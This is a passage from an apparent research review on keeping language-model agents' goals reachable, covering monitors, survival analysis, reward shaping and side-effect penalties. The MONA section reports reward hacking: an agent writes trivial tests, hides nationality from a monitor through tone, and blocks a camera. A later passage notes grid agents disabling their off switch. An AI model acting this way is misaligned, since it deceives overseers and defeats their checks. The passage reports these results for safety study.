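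Shen and colleagues used far more restarts. They began with eight at regular intervals, searched between the points where the success rate fell most, and then used 32 on each side of the largest drop. They marked a "point of no return" only when they could be 95% confident that the agent's chance of success was below 15% from there on. This took an average of 331 restarts per run, but in simulation, the procedure found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually, so no single step accounted for most of the loss.

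The method also requires an exact copy of the environment at every step. Shen and colleagues recreated 70 of the 94 runs they tried, but couldn't recreate the others because some commands printed different results each time. On a live system, an analyst can't restart from just before an email went out, because the recipient already has it.

Asking a person or a model to read the run and mark the first mistake takes much less work, but the marked step is often not the one at which the goal was lost. Shen and colleagues gave the 47 runs to four OpenAI models, with the instructions that Rahman and colleagues had used for their labels. At 66% of the 162 steps the models marked, the agent's chance of success did not fall, and only 7 of the marked steps were the ones with the largest drop. The two newest models also found a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator marked fewer false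 mistakes, but the chance of success did not fall at 5 of the 10 marked steps that the researchers tested.

These results make the labels a poor guide to where to restart, though the labels may still be correct, because a real mistake can leave the chance of success unchanged. In a calculation based on the measured chances, restarting at the best point raised the success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at a model's label lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points. The calculation favours the measured points because it assumes that nobody using them would restart a run that was going to succeed.

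The same caution applies to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, where a language model marked the origin of each error. The median origin was 18% of the way through the run, and in 37 of 88 runs it was earlier than the step human annotators had marked as decisive. In 31% of the failures, a problem was flagged during the run, but no response removed the error.

### Monitors that watch a run

A live monitor's warning about goal loss is useful only before the step that causes it. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that receives the task, the current action and the agent's last five rounds of reasoning, action and observation. It checks for actions the environment cannot execute, for loops and stalls, and for claims or actions that the observations don't support. When it finds one, it advises the agent on its next step, using lessons from earlier recoveries. Its instructions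 include "Do not judge final task success".

This narrow focus works well for the problems it covers. Ji and colleagues copied 200 runs at the moment the monitor stepped in and continued each one with and without its advice. The agent escaped the immediate problem in 60.5% of runs with advice and 33.5% without. Of the 200 pairs, the final score was higher with advice in 74, lower in 25 and the same in 101.

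But a goal loss may not look like a problem in the last five rounds. Buying the 310-dollar ticket is a valid action that moves the booking forward and doesn't repeat an earlier step. The monitor might still flag the 10:40 arrival, because it has the task and the time is on the page. It would be less likely to catch the budget problem. If the agent looked up room prices ten rounds earlier, the monitor doesn't have the information to tell that 590 dollars is too little. Human annotators agreed with the monitor's decision on whether to step in for 86% of 200 samples, but they were also looking for local failures, so this figure doesn't show how well the monitor detects goal loss.

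Showing the monitor more of the run can make the agent perform worse. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, extending the monitor's view from 5 to 15 rounds increased interventions from 227 to 275 and cut the agent's average reward from 0.468 to 0.384. A short, current record of the remaining money, time and bookings might help more than a longer transcript.

The advice can also make an agent more likely to lose the goal. One lesson the system learned in WebShop is to commit to a purchase when only one or two actions remain. This makes sense there because an unfinished purchase earns nothing, but an agent arranging the trip to the hearing might follow the same lesson and buy the wrong ticket sooner.

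Other monitors consider the whole run so far. *AgentForesight* (2026) trains one to raise an alarm at the decisive error, using examples on which several language models agreed. Shen and colleagues' results suggest that such labels often miss the step that matters. *PrefixGuard* (2026) avoids such labels by learning only from whether each run succeeded, so it treats a lost goal and a badly executed plan as the same failure. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) uses the first critical error that the agent never corrected. This is closer to the step at which the goal was lost, although the agent may still have been able to correct the error after that step.

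Monitors that predict failure can also score well by recognising hard tasks. Researchers usually report AUROC, the probability that a monitor rates a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. An agent solved one programming task nine times out of ten and another once in ten. A monitor that labels every run of the second task as risky has an AUROC of 0.9 without looking at any run. Within each task it scores 0.5, so it is no help in deciding which runs of that task to stop.

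Among runs of the same task by the same agent, early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Stopping runs early began to save computation only at scores of about 0.84 to 0.93. A lower score might justify a pause before an irreversible purchase, because a false alarm then adds one check instead of ending a whole run, but a monitor that scores 0.50 is no better than chance.

An agent's stated confidence does not give early warning of failure either. In Li, Yu and colleagues' *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents researched difficult questions on the web and stated their confidence at every step. Confidence at the end of a run separated correct from incorrect answers with an average AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through, no measure of uncertainty exceeded 0.60. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction, which they did in 87% of runs on one benchmark. These agents lost only time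 when a search led nowhere. An agent that can't undo a wrong step is less free to change direction, so its early confidence might predict more, but these experiments do not test that.

### Time-to-failure curves

Once the time of each loss is known, survival analysis can show when in a run the risk is highest. Medical researchers use the same method to study how long patients live after a treatment. If n_i runs still have a reachable goal just before step i, and d_i of them lose it at that step, the estimated chance that the goal survives to step t is

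S(t) = (1 − d_1/n_1)(1 − d_2/n_2) ⋯ (1 − d_t/n_t).

This is the product of survival chances from Wang's model, with observed frequencies in place of the risks q_t. It can include runs that end early without losing the goal. Suppose 10 of 100 runs lose the goal at step 5, another 30 finish successfully before step 10, and 12 of the remaining 60 lose the goal at step 10. The estimated survival is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, although 78 of the 100 runs never lost the goal. The estimate assumes that the 30 finished runs would have faced the same risk as the others had they continued, which is doubtful if their tasks were easier.

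*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applies this method to a task where it is easy to see when the goal is lost. At each of 20 steps, the agent could take one marshmallow and end the run, or keep waiting and receive two at the end. If the goal is to get two, the agent loses it by taking one. Eight mostly small or older models took the marshmallow early in 14,025 of 84,540 runs.

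The models differed in when they took the marshmallow. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low risk of taking it throughout, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite took it mostly near the start. For Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, the risk peaked a second time late in the run. Two agents with the same overall failure rate could therefore need checks at different times. Prompting the agent to play a child instead of an adult multiplied the odds of taking the marshmallow at any step by 8.65.

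In ordinary tasks, it is harder to tell when the goal was lost. PIVOT's results suggest that an analyst who uses the step at which the failure becomes visible will date many losses too late. Restarts instead give a range, such as steps 12 to 15, and survival methods can work with ranges.

Curves that pool many tasks also mix the risk of failure within a run with differences between tasks. Zhao shows that running each task more than once helps separate the two. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length. If it has an even chance on every task, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, both runs will succeed 50% of the time.

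### A test with paired tasks

Researchers could combine these methods to test directly whether an agent keeps the goal reachable. The design proposed here has no results yet. It uses pairs of tasks, each made up of two versions that differ in a single fact. In both versions, the agent must choose between two next steps that look equally good. One of these steps puts the goal out of reach in the trap version, but neither does in the harmless version.

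For the hearing, the agent can choose between two non-refundable flights that cost 420 dollars each and land this evening. One goes to the north airport, where a bus runs into town, and the other to the south airport, where the agent has to make two more calls to book a train. The bus and the train each cost 30 dollars, and there is no other transport. In the trap version, the last bus leaves before the plane lands, and in the harmless version it leaves after. The agent can look up the bus timetable in one call before it buys anything.

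If the agent buys the north ticket in the trap version, it has 480 dollars left. A second ticket would leave 60 dollars, not enough for a room, so the agent can no longer reach the goal. The environment is small enough for a planner to compute R after every action, so the test needs neither restarts nor a judge.

The test has three main measures:

- **Goal loss:** the share of trap versions in which the agent makes the goal unreachable.
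- **Needless caution:** the share of harmless versions in which it avoids the north ticket, gives up or asks the user a question that the timetable answers.
- **Added cost:** the extra calls it makes in the harmless version, compared with the shortest successful route.

The table shows how four simple agents would score.

| Agent | Goal loss | Needless caution | Added calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always buys the north ticket | 100% | 0% | 0 |
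| Always buys the south ticket | 0% | 100% | 2 |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Reads the timetable first | 0% | 0% | 1 |

Goal loss alone would not distinguish the agent that reads the timetable from the one that always takes the longer route, so the researchers should also record whether the agent finishes the task. *Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025) calls a policy "safe" if it never reaches a dead end, but an agent can avoid dead ends without ever finishing.

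Pairs also make the statistics simple. An agent that ignores the timetable is as likely to switch from north in the harmless version to south in the trap version as from south to north. Suppose the agent chooses differently in 24 of 100 pairs, and 20 of those switches are in the right direction. An agent that ignored the timetable would produce a result at least this lopsided less than twice in a thousand tests. The researchers should vary the order and names of the options, and use many different tasks instead of repeating a few. They should also keep the wording fixed, because adding one sentence changed the results considerably in *Seen Is Set in Stone*.

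The same pairs could test a live monitor. A useful monitor would raise an alarm in the trap version before the agent buys the north ticket, and raise none in the harmless version. Because the two versions are otherwise identical, a monitor could not score well just by recognising hard tasks.

Finally, the researchers could vary how many steps ahead the obstacle lies. The missing bus is one step after the flight, but the obstacle could also come five or ten bookings later. The distance at which the agent starts losing the goal more often would show how far ahead it plans in practice, whatever its designers intended.

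## Training agents to keep the goal reachable

A developer who has found the step that put the goal out of reach still has to train the agent not to take it. Training can teach an agent foresight. On household tasks, a policy trained by reinforcement learning succeeded almost exactly as often as FLARE did with its search. But the reward is hard to choose. A single reward at the end of a run gives little information about which step went wrong, while rewards for intermediate steps can teach the agent to collect them instead of reaching the goal.

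### Rewards at the end and along the way

Suppose an agent earns 1 point if the user reaches the hearing on time and nothing otherwise. In one run it searches for flights, buys the $310 ticket, adds the flight to the calendar and orders a taxi, and it scores 0. That score applies equally to all four steps, although only the purchase did any harm. Averaging scores over many runs would show that the purchase was the harmful step, because successful runs also contain searches and taxis, but successes may be too rare for this to work.

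An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 80% of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, completes 1.2% of its runs. If the trainer compares runs in groups of eight, 91% of the groups contain no success. All eight runs in such a group get the same score, so the agent learns nothing from them. *h1* (2025) proves, for a simplified model of long tasks, that the number of runs needed per training update grows exponentially with the length of the task.

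The trainer could instead give the agent 0.1 points for every confirmed booking. The agent would then get feedback early, but it would also get the bonus for booking the 310-dollar ticket. If it can cancel tickets for a full refund, it can also book and cancel forever, collecting 0.1 points each time. In practice, an agent learning to ride a bicycle did something similar. It was rewarded for moving towards its goal, and it learned to ride in a loop.

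### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced faults of this kind to the form of the added reward and worked out which form avoids them. The trainer chooses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state, and adds to the reward for each step

γΦ(next state) − Φ(state),

where γ is the discount factor used in training. Booking a ticket may raise Φ and earn a bonus, but cancelling it lowers Φ again, and the agent pays the bonus back.

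A trainer can teach an agent to keep the goal reachable by setting Φ to an estimate of P*, the chance of success under the best policy. If a purchase then drops Φ from 0.8 to 0, the agent loses 0.8 points long before the user misses the hearing. The table shows this calculation, with γ = 1, for the version of the trip in which the direct flight succeeds 98% of the time and the connecting flight 80%.

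| Step | Φ before | Φ after | Added reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the 310-dollar late ticket | 0.98 | 0 | −0.98 |
| Then orders a taxi | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buys the direct flight | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Buys the connecting ticket | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.18 |
| The traveller makes the connection | 0.80 | 1 | +0.20 |
| The traveller misses the connection | 0.80 | 0 | −0.80 |

The agent loses 0.18 points when it buys the connecting ticket, whether or not the traveller makes the connection. The penalty therefore applies to the decision, and the effects of luck afterwards average out to zero.

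The best policy stays the same because the additions cancel out over a run. Each state's Φ enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Over a run of T steps, the discounted sum is

γ^T Φ(last state) − Φ(first state).

If Φ is 0 once the run has ended, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(first state), which is the same for every run from that starting point. In the example, every successful run earns 0.02 in total and every failed run earns −0.98. The difference is 1 point, as it was without shaping.

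For this to hold, Φ may depend only on the state and not on how the agent got there. The trainer must also use the same Φ when the agent arrives at a state and when it leaves, and the same discount factor as in the rest of training. Φ must drop to 0 however the run ends. If the trainer forgets this for runs that hit a step limit, an agent that stalls in a state with a Φ of 0.9 keeps 0.9 points. If its true chance of success from there is 0.8, stalling earns more reward on average than trying to finish the task.

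Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other addition to it can make a worse policy score highest unless the trainer knows something more about the task.

### When the estimate is wrong

The proof holds for any Φ, including a wrong one. Suppose Φ starts at 0.8, and the estimator counts any booked flight as progress and raises Φ to 0.9 after the late ticket. The agent gains 0.1 for the purchase and loses 0.9 when the run fails. The total is −0.8, the same as for any failed run that starts at 0.8, so an agent that takes all later rewards into account will still learn to avoid the ticket. But because the agent is rewarded immediately for buying it, training will probably take longer. If training stops early or counts only the next few rewards, the agent may keep buying the late ticket.

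Even a correct Φ helps only if the training method can use it. Some methods for language models compare the total rewards of several runs of the same task and give every step in a run the same credit. Shaping has no effect on these comparisons because it subtracts the same amount from each total. Other methods credit each step with the rewards that come after it, which add up to the outcome minus the value of Φ before the step. In the failed run, the search and the purchase each get −0.98, while the taxi gets 0 because Φ had already dropped to 0 when the agent ordered it. Crediting each step only with its own reward would put the whole penalty on the purchase, but then no later reward could correct a wrong Φ.

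Getting a good Φ can take a lot of computation. A planner can compute it exactly in a small environment. Elsewhere, the trainer could restart runs from saved points, as Shen and colleagues did, and use the success rate as Φ. Ten restarts from each state would easily reveal a drop from 0.8 to 0. A drop from 0.98 to 0.80 is only about 1.3 times the standard error of the difference, so noise would often hide it. The success rate also depends on the current agent's ability, so early in training it may be far below P*.

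A trainer may not notice that Φ is wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks for language-model agents, warns that training and evaluation signals can share a bias. If the same model estimates Φ and later grades the agent, it may overrate the late ticket both times.

### Learning dead ends from medical records

In some fields experimenting isn't allowed, so a trainer has only records of past decisions. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* describes a method that learns from such records for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The reward is −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Q_D(s, a) is the highest total reward still achievable after treatment a in state s, so −Q_D is the lowest probability of death that later treatment could achieve. At a dead end, Q_D is −1 for every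 treatment. A second value function, which gives +1 for recovery, serves as a check on the first.

Discounting would spoil this interpretation, because a certain but distant death would look like a small risk.

The method uses Q_D to limit how often a policy may choose each treatment:

probability of choosing a in state s ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a).

If a treatment leads to death or a dead end 80% of the time, the agent may choose it at most 20% of the time. In the hearing example, the agent could never buy the 310-dollar ticket and could buy the connecting ticket at most 80% of the time. This cap only rules out or restricts bad treatments. It doesn't identify the best one, and the records may not contain enough information to find it.

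On its own, the cap is a weak safeguard. Suppose each of 20 steps offers a safe action and one that puts the goal out of reach 5% of the time. The cap allows the agent to take the risky action up to 95% of the time, and an agent that did so would keep the goal reachable in only 38% of runs. The agent also needs a reason to prefer the safe action, such as the shaped reward above.

The researchers tested the method on the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients, of whom 1,881 died. Each step covered four hours, and the 25 possible treatments combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers trained neural networks to estimate the two value functions and held back a fifth of the patients for testing.

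Among the test patients who died, the networks flagged more than 12% of the treatments given 24 hours before death as harmful, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. They classified 2.7% of these patients as having entered a dead end up to 48 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. In 151 patients with enough data before and after their first warning, the estimates for survivors and non-survivors were similar before the warning and diverged after it. The estimates had begun to fall 4 to 8 hours before the warning. The treatments that patients received scored well below the best five of the 25 options.

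These results do not prove that the flagged patients were beyond saving. The strictest warning required a Q_D of −0.25 or lower, which nominally means at least a 25% risk of death, while a true dead end has a Q_D of −1. Doctors also tend to give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients, so a treatment can look harmful because of who received it. The researchers had not tested the method at another hospital or asked clinicians to review its warnings, and they advise against using it without a human expert.

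### Handing over to a recovery policy

An agent that learns by acting needs protection until it becomes competent. In an older method called Recovery RL, a task policy learns the task and a recovery policy learns to avoid accidents. A network called the safety critic estimates the risk of each action the task policy proposes. If the estimate is too high, the recovery policy acts instead.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, found a flaw in this arrangement. The older critic estimates what will happen if the task policy stays in control, and early in training that policy has accidents almost everywhere. They compare this to a learner driver who keeps driving off narrow roads, concludes that they are dangerous and never practises on them. Their own critic assumes that the recovery policy takes over after the action, so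 it blocks an action only if even the recovery policy could probably not prevent an accident. The two critics differ in the same way as the agent's own chance of success and P*.

Both methods were tested on simulated robots that had to reach targets without entering forbidden areas. Any violation ended the run. Each cell of the table gives the average reward, followed by the share of test runs with a violation.

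| Robot | No safety measures | Recovery RL | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 12.6; 75.3% | 1.2; 7.8% | 14.1; 3.5% |
| Car | 16.7; 73.0% | 1.8; 4.3% | 15.4; 9.1% |
| Four-legged | 17.0; 90.8% | 7.0; 22.0% | 7.0; 4.8% |

Recovery RL kept the point and car robots fairly safe, mostly by preventing them from doing the task. The new method let them do it, though the car had more violations than under Recovery RL. During training, the point robot had 236 violations with the new method and 12,375 without any safety measures. These counts exclude violations in the two million recorded steps on which the researchers first trained the critic. After training, the car did better with a rival method that learned safety by trial and error, earning a reward of 18.7 with violations in 3.5% of runs. But it had 6,199 violations during training, compared with 786 under the new method.

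The critic and recovery policy can also protect an agent that somebody else has trained. Adding them to the four-legged robot trained without safety measures cut the share of runs with violations from 90.8% to 0.2%, but also lowered the reward from 17.0 to 13.3. The recovery policy had to intervene in 78% of steps, so most of the robot's actions no longer came from its original policy.

The proof that this method avoids every dead end assumes a deterministic environment in which an accident follows within H steps of entering a dead end. The critic's threshold has to be γ^H, where γ is its discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and H = 30, the threshold is about 0.04, so even a small error in the critic's estimate could let the agent enter a dead end. A robot usually crashes soon after the crash becomes unavoidable, but a software agent may carry on for hundreds of steps after deleting the wrong file,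 which makes its dead ends harder for such a critic to learn.

### Training on longer tasks

Long tasks are difficult to train on even when each decision is easy. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks that used the same rules and reasoning but needed different numbers of actions. Length alone made training unstable, because the agent had trouble finding successful runs and it was hard to tell which decisions had produced them.

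Kim and colleagues either gave the agent larger actions that each combine several steps or divided the task into subgoals. These two changes made training more stable and improved results in Sudoku, web navigation and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a traffic jam. With either change, the agent has fewer decisions in a row to get right before it earns a reward.

Agents trained on the shorter tasks could often handle longer ones without more training. Other researchers have found less transfer. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a small model learned four-step tasks perfectly by imitating correct actions, but it completed only 25% of eight-step tasks and no 16-step tasks. Even when given a correct history up to each step, its accuracy on steps after the fourth was 68.8% in the eight-step tasks and 50.4% in the 16-step ones. These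 error rates roughly account for the results, since four steps at 68.8% give a success rate of 22% and 12 steps at 50.4% give a rate of almost zero. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (2026), Tong, Ye and colleagues trained models to find shortest paths, and the models handled new maps but failed on longer problems.

A common compromise is to start with short tasks and gradually lengthen them. In *h1*'s simplified model, this trains the agent as efficiently as a separate reward for every step, but nobody has to supply those rewards. *KLong* (2026) uses a version of this for tasks that can take more than 12 hours, raising the time limit in stages.

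However, short tasks may leave out the traps. Kim and colleagues kept the decision rules identical at every length, so a short puzzle could teach an agent everything it needed for a long one. In Rush Hour, the player can also slide every car back, so no move makes the puzzle unsolvable. But a purchase that causes trouble ten bookings later does no harm in a task with four bookings. An agent trained only on tasks that short would learn that the purchase is fine. To prevent this, the trainer has to include long tasks or put the delayed consequence into Φ.

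Training an agent on longer recorded runs can also teach it to keep making changes when it should stop, and each unnecessary change risks damaging the work. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents trained on recorded runs of different lengths. The agent trained on the longest runs recovered best from errors, but on one text-editing task it succeeded in only 3 of 8 attempts, compared with 5 of 8 for an agent trained on runs half as long. On a web-scraping task, it often wrote a working program, noticed a minor formatting problem and then broke the program while trying to fix it.

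### Choosing subgoals that can lead to the goal

Subgoals bring the next reward closer, but they can bring back the problem of the booking bonus. If the subgoal is "buy a ticket", buying the 310-dollar ticket achieves it but puts the hearing out of reach. Bundling steps carries a similar risk. An agent whose single action is "buy the cheapest flight and order a taxi" cannot notice the arrival time between the two steps.

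A safe subgoal must leave a route to the goal, as must the safe set of a controller with a short horizon. "Hold a ticket that lands this evening and have at least 180 dollars left" meets this requirement because the 180 dollars covers the room. *HiMAC* (2026), which trains language-model agents at two levels, attributes irreversible failures to small deviations that build up when an agent chooses one step at a time. Adding a level that sets subgoals can prevent these failures only if the subgoals don't lead to dead ends themselves.

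Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dream What I Can*, choose subgoals for robots by reachability and utility. Reachability measures how easily the robot can get from one state to another, and utility measures how much of the task a state completes. A state just ahead is easy to reach but completes little of the task, while a distant one may be useful but too hard to reach in one go.

Their system, DreamCan, learns both measures from videos of people operating robots. The reachability of one state from another is the average of γ^τ, where τ is the number of steps needed to get there. It is 0 if the robot never gets there. For each video, the system then picks the sequence of frames with the lowest total of

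−log(reachability of each subgoal from the one before),

plus a penalty for uneven spacing and minus a bonus for the utility of the last subgoal. A video model trained on these sequences then generates subgoal images for new situations, and a small control policy carries them out.

Because the logarithms are added up, one impossible transition ruins the whole sequence. Suppose holding the late ticket has a reachability of 0.95, but being at the hearing has a reachability of 0 from there. The system replaces that 0 with a tiny number such as 0.001, so the sequence gets a penalty of about 7. A sequence through the evening flight, with a reachability of 0.9 for each part, gets a penalty of only 0.2. An easy first subgoal can't make up for a later state that the agent can no longer reach, as long as the sequence includes that state.

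In a simulated set of long robot tasks, DreamCan succeeded 91.2% of the time. Without reachability, it chose subgoals by progress but didn't check whether the robot could reach them, and its success rate fell to 78.0%, below the 82.4% for evenly spaced subgoals. Without utility, the rate fell to 74.2%. On a real two-armed robot, DreamCan folded a cardboard box in 40% of 20 attempts, compared with 10% for evenly spaced subgoals, and packed new combinations of objects in 65%, compared with 20%.

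The measure can detect a detour. In one video, the operator picked up a nut, dropped it and picked it up again about 100 frames later. The system rated the second grasp as easy to reach from the first, at 0.80, whereas a measure based only on elapsed time would have given 0.004. The system could therefore skip the mistake when choosing subgoals.

But this measure of reachability mixes speed with reliability, because it discounts each step by a factor of 0.95. Like any strongly discounted reward, it can favour a risky shortcut over a safe detour. The robots could also pick up what they dropped, so the experiments show that reachable subgoals are easier to carry out, which isn't enough for an agent that might lose the goal for good.

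### The case against far-sighted training

The methods so far train an agent to give up a gain now for a better result later. The same ability lets an agent learn to cheat over several steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps working together. For example, an agent might first weaken a test and then pass it. Each step can look acceptable to the person checking it.

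Their remedy, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains the agent to maximise only

immediate reward + approval.

Approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful an action will be later, made without seeing the outcome. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent also receives credit for all the rewards that follow the action. With MONA, it gains nothing from setting up a later reward unless the overseer can see why the step is useful. The agent can still act with foresight supplied by the overseer.

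This resembles shaping, but a mistake in the judgement has different consequences. With potential-based shaping, later rewards eventually correct a wrong Φ. MONA removes this correction by design, because later rewards may result from cheating. An overseer who notices that the 310-dollar flight lands at 10:40 can teach the agent to avoid it before anyone misses a hearing. If the overseer overlooks the arrival time and approves, the agent will learn to buy the ticket, and missed hearings won't correct that behaviour.

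### Three experiments with MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote tests for a programming task and then a program that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its programs could easily pass. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

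In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used this summary to decide on the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and the monitor rarely penalised it. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this model's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA model's stayed about the same. The MONA model earned roughly the best score possible without knowing the nationality.

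In the third setting, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the run when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera and then earned the reward more than once. With MONA's single-step horizon and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with very inaccurate approval, they found a horizon that was long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to block the camera for extra reward.

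In another test, the researchers gave each loan summary to a fixed copy of the model and used the result of the copy's decision as approval, in place of an overseer's judgment. The cheating came back because the model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy. Estimating Φ from restarts has the same weakness, since it also rates a step by what happens afterwards.

This matters more when the measured outcome can differ from the user's goal. In the hearing example, the trainer can safely let real outcomes correct Φ, because the agent can't make a plane land earlier by describing it well, and a program can check the remaining money. If the outcome is another model's opinion of a report, the agent may learn to influence that opinion instead, so an overseer's prediction is the safer guide.

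### What short-sighted training costs

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to leading players, so an overseer would probably have rejected it, but it turned out to be brilliant. MONA also does nothing against cheating in a single step, such as writing a program that just returns the answers the tests expect. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for much more capable systems whose plans people can no longer check. In January 2025, they thought that existing systems did not need it and recommended better monitoring instead.

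Good approval also takes a lot of work if a person has to judge every step. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried to replace the ideal approval in the camera setting with a learned one. Two classifiers estimated whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour or to the trick, and the difference between their estimates served as approval.

| Training | Blocked the camera and cheated | Did the task as intended |
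|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows use data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, so they are not an independent replication. Heath trained the agent in the last row for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million for the original agents. It never cheated, but it usually failed to get a box into the hole, so it had little opportunity to cheat. This small pilot therefore leaves open whether learned approval would still prevent cheating after full training.

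## Keeping options open when the goal is only partly known

So far, the goal has been clear enough to test whether an agent can still reach it, but users seldom state a goal that fully. Suppose a user asks an agent to put five years of customer orders into a searchable database. The agent can store them in an online service that uses its own format and has no export function, or in an open format that other programs can read. If the user will later need to export the orders, choosing the online service puts part of the goal out of reach, even though the user never mentioned exporting.

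The agent cannot compute R for a goal it does not know, but it could average over the possible goals:

expected reachability = Σ w_g · R_g(state), over all possible goals g.

R_g is 1 if goal g is still reachable and 0 otherwise, and w_g is the probability that g is what the user wants. If there is a 30% chance that the user needs to export, choosing the online service puts that goal out of reach and lowers the sum of w_g R_g over all goals from 1 to 0.7.

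Usually nobody supplies the list of goals or their probabilities. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers proposed several ways to do without them by preserving the agent's ability to achieve many different goals. They wanted to prevent side effects, meaning damage that the reward does not penalize, such as a vase broken on the way to a target. They tested their methods on simple agents in small grids.

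### Three ways to count lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treat every possible state of the world as a goal that somebody might have. They define the reachability of state y from state x, written reach(x, y), as the expected value of γ^N under the best policy, where N is the number of steps needed and γ a discount factor. The penalty for being in state s instead of a baseline state s′ is the average loss of reachability over all |S| states:

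d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0), over all states x.

The agent receives the task reward minus β · d, where β sets the weight of the penalty.

A robot on a grid of two rows and three columns has to get from the top left square to the top right. Entering the top middle square breaks a vase. There are 11 states, five with the vase intact and six with it broken. Without discounting, all 11 are reachable at first, but only six are after the vase breaks, so the penalty is 5/11, or about 0.45. The detour through the bottom row takes two more moves and has no penalty. If the robot loses 1 point per move and the penalty is applied once, it takes the detour when β, the weight on the penalty, is above 4.4.

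Older methods checked only whether the agent could return to its starting state, so they penalized breaking a hundred vases no more than breaking one. In one test grid, the agent had to push a box out of its way, and pushing it in either direction made the exact starting state unreachable. An agent with the older penalty took the shortest path and pushed the box into a corner, where it could no longer be moved. An agent with the relative reachability penalty took a slightly longer path that left the box movable.

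Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace states with a set of auxiliary rewards, which stand for other things the agent might have to do. Q_i(s, a) is the highest total reward of type i that the agent can still earn after action a. The penalty compares this with doing nothing (∅):

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

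The agent's reward is the task reward minus λ · penalty/scale, where the scale is the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅). Suppose one auxiliary reward in the vase grid gives a point for ending with an intact vase and another gives a point for ending in the bottom right square. Ignoring distance, the agent can earn both points if it does nothing, but only the second once it breaks the vase. The penalty for breaking the vase is therefore 1, and the scale is 2. Turner and colleagues set λ to 0.67, so breaking the vase lowers the agent's reward by about a third of a point.

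The auxiliary rewards don't have to resemble the user's goal. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in their small grids. They argue that many goals depend on the same things, so protecting some goals tends to protect others. For instance, spilled paint interferes with every goal that requires a clean factory floor.

The penalty applies to gains in the agent's ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its own off switch can do more afterwards, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage this. In the tests, agents penalised only for losses did disable the switch. But penalising gains also discourages useful changes, such as adding an export function to a database that has none.

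Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the reason side effects matter, which is that the user may want something else next. They pay the agent for being able to do it:

extra reward(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · V_i(s), over all possible future tasks i.

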